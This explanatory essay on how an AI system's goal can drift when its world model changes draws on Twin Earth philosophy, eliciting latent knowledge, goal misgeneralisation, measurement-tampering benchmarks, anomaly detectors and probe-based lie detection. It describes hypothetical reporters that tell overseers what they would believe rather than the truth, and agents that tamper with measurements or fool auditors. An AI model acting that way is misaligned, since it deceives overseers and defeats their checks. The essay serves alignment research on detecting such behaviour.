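The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) explains the argument with a man called Oscar and a planet called Twin Earth. Twin Earth looks exactly like Earth, but its rivers and taps contain XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes just like water. Somebody moves Oscar there in his sleep. At first, his word "water" still refers to H₂O. Externalists say that after he has spent years drinking XYZ and talking to the locals about it, his word, and the thoughts he expresses with it, refer to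 XYZ.

Oscar notices nothing. Tyler Burge, who discussed such cases in 1988, wrote that the person "would have no signs of the differences in his thoughts", as notes from the University of Notre Dame quote him. In 1989 Paul Boghossian turned this into an argument about memory:

1. If Oscar has forgotten nothing, he still knows whatever he knew before the move.
2. He has forgotten nothing.
3. He doesn't now know that he used to have thoughts about H₂O, because he no longer has the concept he would need.
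4. He therefore didn't know what he was thinking before the move either.

The third step depends on what happened to the old concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* notes that some philosophers think the new concept replaces the old one, while others think Oscar keeps both but can't tell them apart. Both can happen in software. A profile that updates after every login gradually loses the old person's data, while a list of undated records keeps both people's data without showing which data belongs to whom.

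Burge had already replied to the basic worry about self-knowledge. If Oscar thinks, "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet", he can't be wrong, because having that thought includes thinking that water is wet. The thought is still true after the move, but it is true whichever liquid it is about, so he can't use it to find out whether anything has changed.

A machine's check on itself can be uninformative in the same way. If the diamond maximiser checks whether it is still pursuing diamonds by using its current concept of diamond, the check will pass both before and after a shift. Likewise, the clinic's software would confirm that messages for a patient's number are going to that number, even after the number had been reassigned.

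Ted Warfield gave Boghossian a different reply, that to know something a person has to rule out only the relevant alternatives, not every alternative. A driver can know there is a barn beside the road without checking that it isn't a painted stage set, unless the area is full of stage sets. Since secret agents don't normally move people to other planets, Oscar's neighbours on Earth can know their own thoughts without ruling out a switch. Boghossian had pointed out that in some possible situations switches would be relevant. Warfield answered that this shows only that externalism doesn't guarantee self-knowledge, not that the two are incompatible.

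Peter Ludlow objected that switches are common in real life. For example, "chicory" and "endive" have swapped meanings in British and American English, so an American who moves to Britain could start thinking about a different plant without noticing. Warfield replied that even frequent switches would not make externalism incompatible with self-knowledge, because in some other possible world externalism could be true and people could still know their own thoughts.

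Warfield's reply seems right about what externalism implies, but it gives little reassurance to anyone who relies on a phone number. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* notes that many philosophers count switching as a relevant alternative where it actually occurs. Phone numbers are reassigned often enough that a clinic can't dismiss the possibility as far-fetched. The developers of an AI system that keeps learning have even less reason to dismiss an ontology shift, since they want the system to improve its model of the world.

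### What internal evidence can show

The philosophers' examples concern language and thought, but they suggest a limit that also applies to software. Evidence that is equally likely whether or not a change has occurred does not alter the odds of a change. If a number has about a 19% chance of having been reassigned after five years, rereading the patient's file gives the clinic no reason to revise that figure.

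Oscar's case is extreme because nothing he can observe differs between the two planets. A stranger who gets a patient's number usually behaves differently from the patient, so a clinic that monitors replies has some evidence of the change. An ontology shift can be even easier to notice. The diamond maximiser detects the atom splitting, and its developers may be able to see that its model has changed. They can't tell from this evidence alone whether the revised goal still refers to what they intended.

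That requires outside information, such as the carrier's records or an answer from the designers. Arbital points out that an agent must find its programmers in its new model before it can ask them, and its description of "programmer" may have failed along with its description of "diamond". The clinic makes a similar mistake if it texts a patient's old number to ask whether the number still belongs to the patient.

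## What could keep an AI system's goal attached to the intended thing?

An agent with a goal about diamonds needs some way to find them in its new model when it revises its model of the world. Arbital's page on ontology identification suggests three ways: search for something with the structure of a diamond, search for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, or ask the programmers. Other researchers have tried to translate a goal directly from one model into another, to make AI systems report what they know, and to work out which concepts would survive a change of model.

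### Structure, causes and questions

None of Arbital's suggestions works if the agent's model can be any computer program, because nobody would know where in the program to look for its representation of the intended thing. The page therefore proposes restricting the agent to models built from objects, causes and categories that its designers can read.

The designers could then describe a diamond by its structure rather than by a label such as "type 6". In Arbital's example, the agent looks for things that contain six each of three kinds of small parts and share some of those parts with four similar neighbours. In today's physics, these are carbon atoms with six electrons, six protons and six neutrons. The agent can repeat the search whenever its model changes.

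The designers still have to guess how a future model will represent diamond, and they can easily get a detail wrong. The description requires six neutrons, so it excludes carbon-13, which has seven and makes up about 1.1% of natural carbon. The search would also reject any atom with a carbon-13 neighbour. Since each atom has four neighbours, it would reject 1 − 0.989⁵, or about 5%, of the atoms in an ordinary diamond. Designers can correct this because they know about neutrons, but they can't do the same for a theory that nobody has thought of yet.

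Another approach, which requires less physics, is to show the agent many pictures of diamonds and have it look for whatever in its model produced them. But every picture has a long chain of causes, including the camera and the lamp, and some of the pictures may show glass. Paul Christiano raised a stranger objection, which applies to an agent advanced enough to reason about distant superintelligent beings. If those beings simulated many copies of the agent and showed them the same pictures, the agent might conclude that it was probably one of the copies. The most probable cause of its pictures would then be whatever the simulators had chosen.

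Either search can turn up several candidates. Arbital recommends asking the programmers to decide, especially when the candidates would lead to different plans. This is sensible only if the term "programmer" still refers to the right people in the new model. A rule for asking somebody else who the programmers are would have the same problem, because the AI system would then have to identify that other person. Arbital suggests identifying the programmers as the agents that caused the AI system's code to exist, so asking them also depends on a search for causes, which could turn up somebody who stole the code and modified it as well.

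An assistant that knows its user only through an account may not notice when someone else takes over the account. Suppose it orders a patient's medication and is told to check with the user when it is unsure. A stranger gets the patient's old phone number, resets the password and requests delivery to a new address. The assistant asks the user to confirm, but the question goes to the stranger, as would any further questions. The assistant needs a way to reach the patient outside the account, such as through a pharmacist who knows them. The developers of an AI system have a similar safeguard if they can stop or correct it directly, without waiting for it to reach them.

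### Translating a goal from one model into another

An agent could match its whole old model to its new one instead of searching for diamonds. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) works out this approach for small models.

Each model has a finite number of states. For every action *x*, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. A matrix $A$ gives the probability of each thing the agent might see in each state. The old model has the subscript 0 and the new one the subscript 1. The agent looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a map φ⁻¹ in the opposite direction. It chooses both to minimise

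$$\sum_x \left[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) \right] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

Here *D* adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns of two matrices. The sum over actions is small if the agent can translate a state into the other model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the prediction back with little error. The remaining terms compare what the two models predict the agent will see. These terms follow de Blanc's description rather than his printed formula, which has an extra factor in each that doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states it maps to.

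In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program found several imperfect solutions from random starting points, and the best of ten runs gave this map. The last row shows what would happen to a different goal.

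| Square in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The right end remains the right end, as most people would expect. An agent whose goal was old square 3 would prefer new square 4 and give the middle square half value. That is a reasonable compromise, but it is based on the shapes of the two corridors and doesn't take into account why the designers wanted the agent in square 3.

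De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computing for large models. The method also requires both models to have the same actions and sensors. More basically, the map preserves only distinctions that the old model could make. Suppose the old model had one state for "diamond on the pedestal", and the new one has separate states for a real diamond and a fake that looks and behaves the same in every way the old model could predict. Both new states map to the same old one, so the agent would assign them the same utility.

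### Asking the system what it knows

If the new model distinguishes the fake from the real diamond, the designers could try asking the system which one it has. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and the system carries out a plan whose forecast looks good to people. Some forecasts look good only because a thief has put a screen in front of the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere. The designers therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state.

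They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer, and two very different reporters could do well on those:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault.
- The *human simulator* takes the forecast video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

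| What happens | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A thief takes it openly | An empty pedestal | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| A thief takes it behind a screen | A diamond | "Safe" | "Stolen" |

People can label the first two cases correctly but not the last. On those two, the reporters give the same answers and get the same scores, so the data alone don't favour the translator. If the labellers make mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces them.

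Christiano and colleagues looked for a training penalty that would penalise the simulator more than the translator. One idea is to penalise complexity, because the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor's model while the model of human reasoning does not, so for a large enough predictor the penalty would favour the simulator.

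Another idea is to reward reporters for answering early in the predictor's calculation. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed that a theft occurs, while the simulator needs the finished video. Christiano and colleagues give the counterexample of a thief who first makes the camera show the diamond forever and decides later whether to steal it. Once the tampering is complete, a reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, so it can answer "safe" before the predictor has computed whether the theft takes place.

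A proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* would reward reporters for varied answers, because the simulator outputs "safe" whether the diamond on the screen is real or fake. But a simulator could vary its answers by choosing at random among the explanations that fit the video.

These failures are hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they could construct a plausible failure. Some of the rejected methods might work well enough on real systems.

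Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a more general result. They call an answer honest if the agent considers it the most probable one. Suppose the judge of the answers makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. A training method that does not favor any particular agent among those that perform perfectly in training can then produce one that predicts the judge's opinion rather than answering honestly. If the judge's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs as well as possible predicts the judge's opinion.

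The proof shows that a method relying only on behaviour can't guarantee honesty. It doesn't show how likely an agent is to be dishonest, and a method that also examines the agent's internal workings may avoid the problem. The proof assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the vault problem can arise without any ontology shift. With a shift, as Friedl and colleagues point out, it may be unclear what an honest answer would be, because the question may not correspond to anything in the agent's model.

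### Goals that coincide during training

The same proof covers *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues' definition requires the agent to remain competent in the new situations, so merely failing at an unfamiliar task doesn't count.

In one example, an agent learns to judge whether programs are correct from an engineer's labels, which are always right during training. It could learn either to recognise correct programs or to predict the engineer's label, and it would get a perfect training score either way. Suppose a company then gives it 100 programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. An agent that recognises correct programs would reject all 100, while one that predicts the engineer's label would accept them all.

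This is closer to a record error than a referent swap, because the agent's goal was the engineer's approval from the start. It can look like a swap because the agent seems to pursue the right goal and then a different one.

### When measurements and facts disagree

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault example into an experiment. It uses short, generated programs in which a list called a vault starts with a diamond in it. A robber and a protector then run commands that may remove the diamond, replace it or alter the vault's sensors. Three measurements cover the shine of the vault's contents, their hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one example, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, while other commands fake the shine and the description.

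The researchers trained language models to predict the measurements. They then tried to turn each model into a detector of fake successes, cases where every measurement is positive but the diamond is gone. The training data contained 5,000 simple programs in which the measurements were always right and 20,000 harder ones in which they might be wrong. The detector never saw the true answers for the harder programs. In one technique, the researchers trained the detector on cases where the measurements contradicted each other, hoping it would learn to recognise tampering in general.

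They repeated this with three other tasks. The table's middle column gives the chance that the underlying model ranks a random positive measurement above a random negative one, where guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Accuracy at predicting measurements | Result of the detection techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 97% | Four beat the simple methods |
| Stories about an AI system that may fool its auditors | 92% | Three beat the simple methods but remained far from the best possible |
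| Features of rewritten text | 84% | Two beat the simple methods |
| Programs that may pass their tests by luck | 77% | None did clearly better than the simple methods |

The last task is the most realistic. One of its faulty programs should add two numbers but doubles the first one instead, and it passes because the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. It is also the task where the underlying model was worst at predicting the measurements, which probably explains much of the failure, since a detector can't use information about tampering that the model lacks.

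It is unclear how well the techniques did on the vault. Roger and colleagues write in their discussion that none came close to a detector trained on the true answers, but in their summary table they describe four as close to it. They also warn that techniques that succeed on such artificial programs might rely on patterns that real tampering wouldn't have.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes a more recent experiment that looked for unusual activity inside language models. The researchers trained models to answer correctly if a question came with one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule if it came with one of 16 others, such as Bob. They trained detectors to recognize normal activity using easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested the detectors on hard questions with new names of both kinds.

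The best detector ranked a random faulty case above a random normal one 93.6% of the time for the model Mistral 7B, but only 79.1% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B. It had also been given the unlabeled test questions in advance. Detectors without that access, which are the kind needed to catch a problem the first time it occurs, did somewhat worse. For Llama, average results on everything except arithmetic were below 80%, and many were close to chance. No detector worked for every model and task.

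### Reading beliefs from inside a model

A *probe* is a simple formula that estimates something from a model's internal activity, such as whether the model treats a statement as true. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes recovered correct answers from models that had given wrong ones. A direct translator has to do roughly the same thing.

Probes can transfer well between settings. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), probes trained on plain statements and then applied to statements in a chat format ranked true statements above false ones 92% of the time in Llama 3.3 70B and 99% of the time in Qwen 3 8B. But the paper cautions that such probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement sounds. If so, a probe might not distinguish a plausible falsehood from a true statement, which is the vault problem again. *Probing the Geometry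 of Truth* (2025) identifies the main difficulty as finding patterns that still work for questions people can't check, and tests on statements with known answers can't show whether a pattern does.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a detector for models that know an answer and give another. It scores how strongly the model's internal activity indicates recognition of each option in a multiple-choice question. It then subtracts the score of the option the model chose from the highest score:

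$$D = \max_j r_j - r_{\text{chosen}}$$

If the model's activity gives 2.1 for option A and 0.4 for option B, and the model answers B, *D* is 1.7. If it answers A, *D* is zero. The detector doesn't need an answer key, but it needs a copy of the model from before the modification under investigation to learn how the model represents recognition. If the modification also changes that representation, the scores could be misleading.

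Asking directly may work fairly well for the most capable models in ordinary cases. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred each model's belief about a case from many different responses, then tested how much a single question about probability revealed. For the best models, that one answer accounted for over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance. Weak models did significantly worse. This is good evidence that capable models' stated probabilities are consistent with their other answers, but a human simulator could also be consistent if it always simulated the same person.

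### Concepts that another model must contain

If some concepts appear in every good model of the world, a goal defined by them should survive a change of model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which this is certain. A *latent* is something a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the temperature of a gas. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world, such as two separate regions of the gas. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

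$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \qquad \text{(mediation)}$$

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) \qquad \text{(redundancy)}$$

Mediation means that someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other. Redundancy means that either part is enough to work out Λ. Temperature approximately meets both conditions. Either region gives a good estimate of it. Someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the motion of molecules in one region by observing those in the other.

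Suppose Alice and Bob have different models of the gas. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latents satisfy mediation, then Bob's latents determine the value of Alice's. In the exact case, this is because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent for any fixed value of Bob's latents. But $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant. So Alice's latent has only one value for each value of Bob's latents.

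No weaker condition on Alice's latent would give her this guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because someone who already knows $X_1$ learns nothing more about it from $X_2$. For the guarantee to hold in that case, Alice's latent must be something Bob can work out from $X_1$ alone. By the same argument, he must also be able to work it out from $X_2$ alone.

The result also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. If every possible bias is equally likely, the second batch almost determines which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty. (A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.) By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's exact bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

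Information shared by different parts of a diamond could help an agent keep track of diamond when it replaces a model of classical atoms with one of nuclei and electrons. Either half of a crystal is enough to identify it as diamond, and the two models largely agree about its chemistry. If the new model explains everything the halves have in common, it must contain enough information to identify diamond, even if nothing in it is labeled "diamond".

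But the theorem doesn't provide the translation. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The theorem also assumes that both models divide the relevant part of the world in the same way and make the same predictions about it. People want advanced AI systems partly because these systems can predict things that people can't, so the assumption may fail in just the cases where people need help. But the models only need to agree about some observations, and people and AI systems presumably agree about a great deal.

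The choice of observations matters too. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two cameras in the vault, either one shows whether there appears to be a diamond, but neither reveals a perfect fake, so only the appearance of a diamond is redundant. Chemical tests on two samples would be a better choice. Measuring the samples' radioactivity could also show whether the diamond consists of carbon-14, but the agent can't use the theorem to decide whether such a diamond counts.

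A result from August 2026 extends the theory to latents that are partly random, and so can't be worked out exactly from the observations. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where "∃" means "there exists", had presented a proof that whenever such a latent approximately meets the conditions, a latent without randomness also does, with an error about nine times as large, but one step of the proof was invalid. Lorell replaced it with a computer-checked proof in which the total error can be up to 1,771 times as large, and others soon reduced the factor to 96. If the original errors add up to 0.01 bits, the upper limit on the new latent's error has fallen from 17.7 bits, which is useless for most purposes, to just under one bit. Numerical tests suggest that the true factor is about two.

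### Which remedies for identifiers carry over?

Change detection partly carries over to AI systems' goals. Just as a clinic can save a model's replies on the day it approves the model, a developer can save a copy of the model and later compare its internal activity with the current version's. This can reveal that a concept has changed, but not whether the change is harmful, and developers update models because they want some of the models' concepts to improve. Most alarms could therefore come from harmless changes, as they do for the clinic that monitors its patients' logins.

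An issuer's registry is of almost no use for a goal term such as "diamond", because no one issues the term. Developers could record what they meant by each term in a goal, with examples. But the record wouldn't help with cases they never considered, which are the ones where the agent most needs guidance.

A developer can keep a model's concepts the same by pinning it, which means fixing its exact version and preventing it from learning. The model then stops improving, and it can still misapply a goal in situations that its training didn't cover.

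A more flexible rule would borrow from the counter that programmers attach to a reused memory address. Developers could store each goal with the version number of the model they wrote it for. When they install a new model, the system would not use the old goal until someone had checked it. This would make an ontology shift visible at each planned update. The rule would work less well for a system that learns continuously, because every version is slightly new and developers would have to decide how much change requires a check.

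The practice of keeping original records carries over better to AI systems. A hospital that stores each source record separately can undo a false merge, and developers who keep the examples and explanations behind a goal can use them to fit the goal to a new model. Recommender companies already do something similar when they retrain on new product codes. But if the old examples couldn't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, they won't do so in the new model either.

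The rule of choosing a response by the harm it could do may be the easiest to apply to AI systems, because it doesn't require anyone to know what the goal now refers to. A clinic that suspects a swap removes medication names from its texts and keeps the patient's file. An AI system that has just changed its model of matter could postpone anything irreversible, such as melting down the old diamonds, until its developers have checked what it now counts as diamond.
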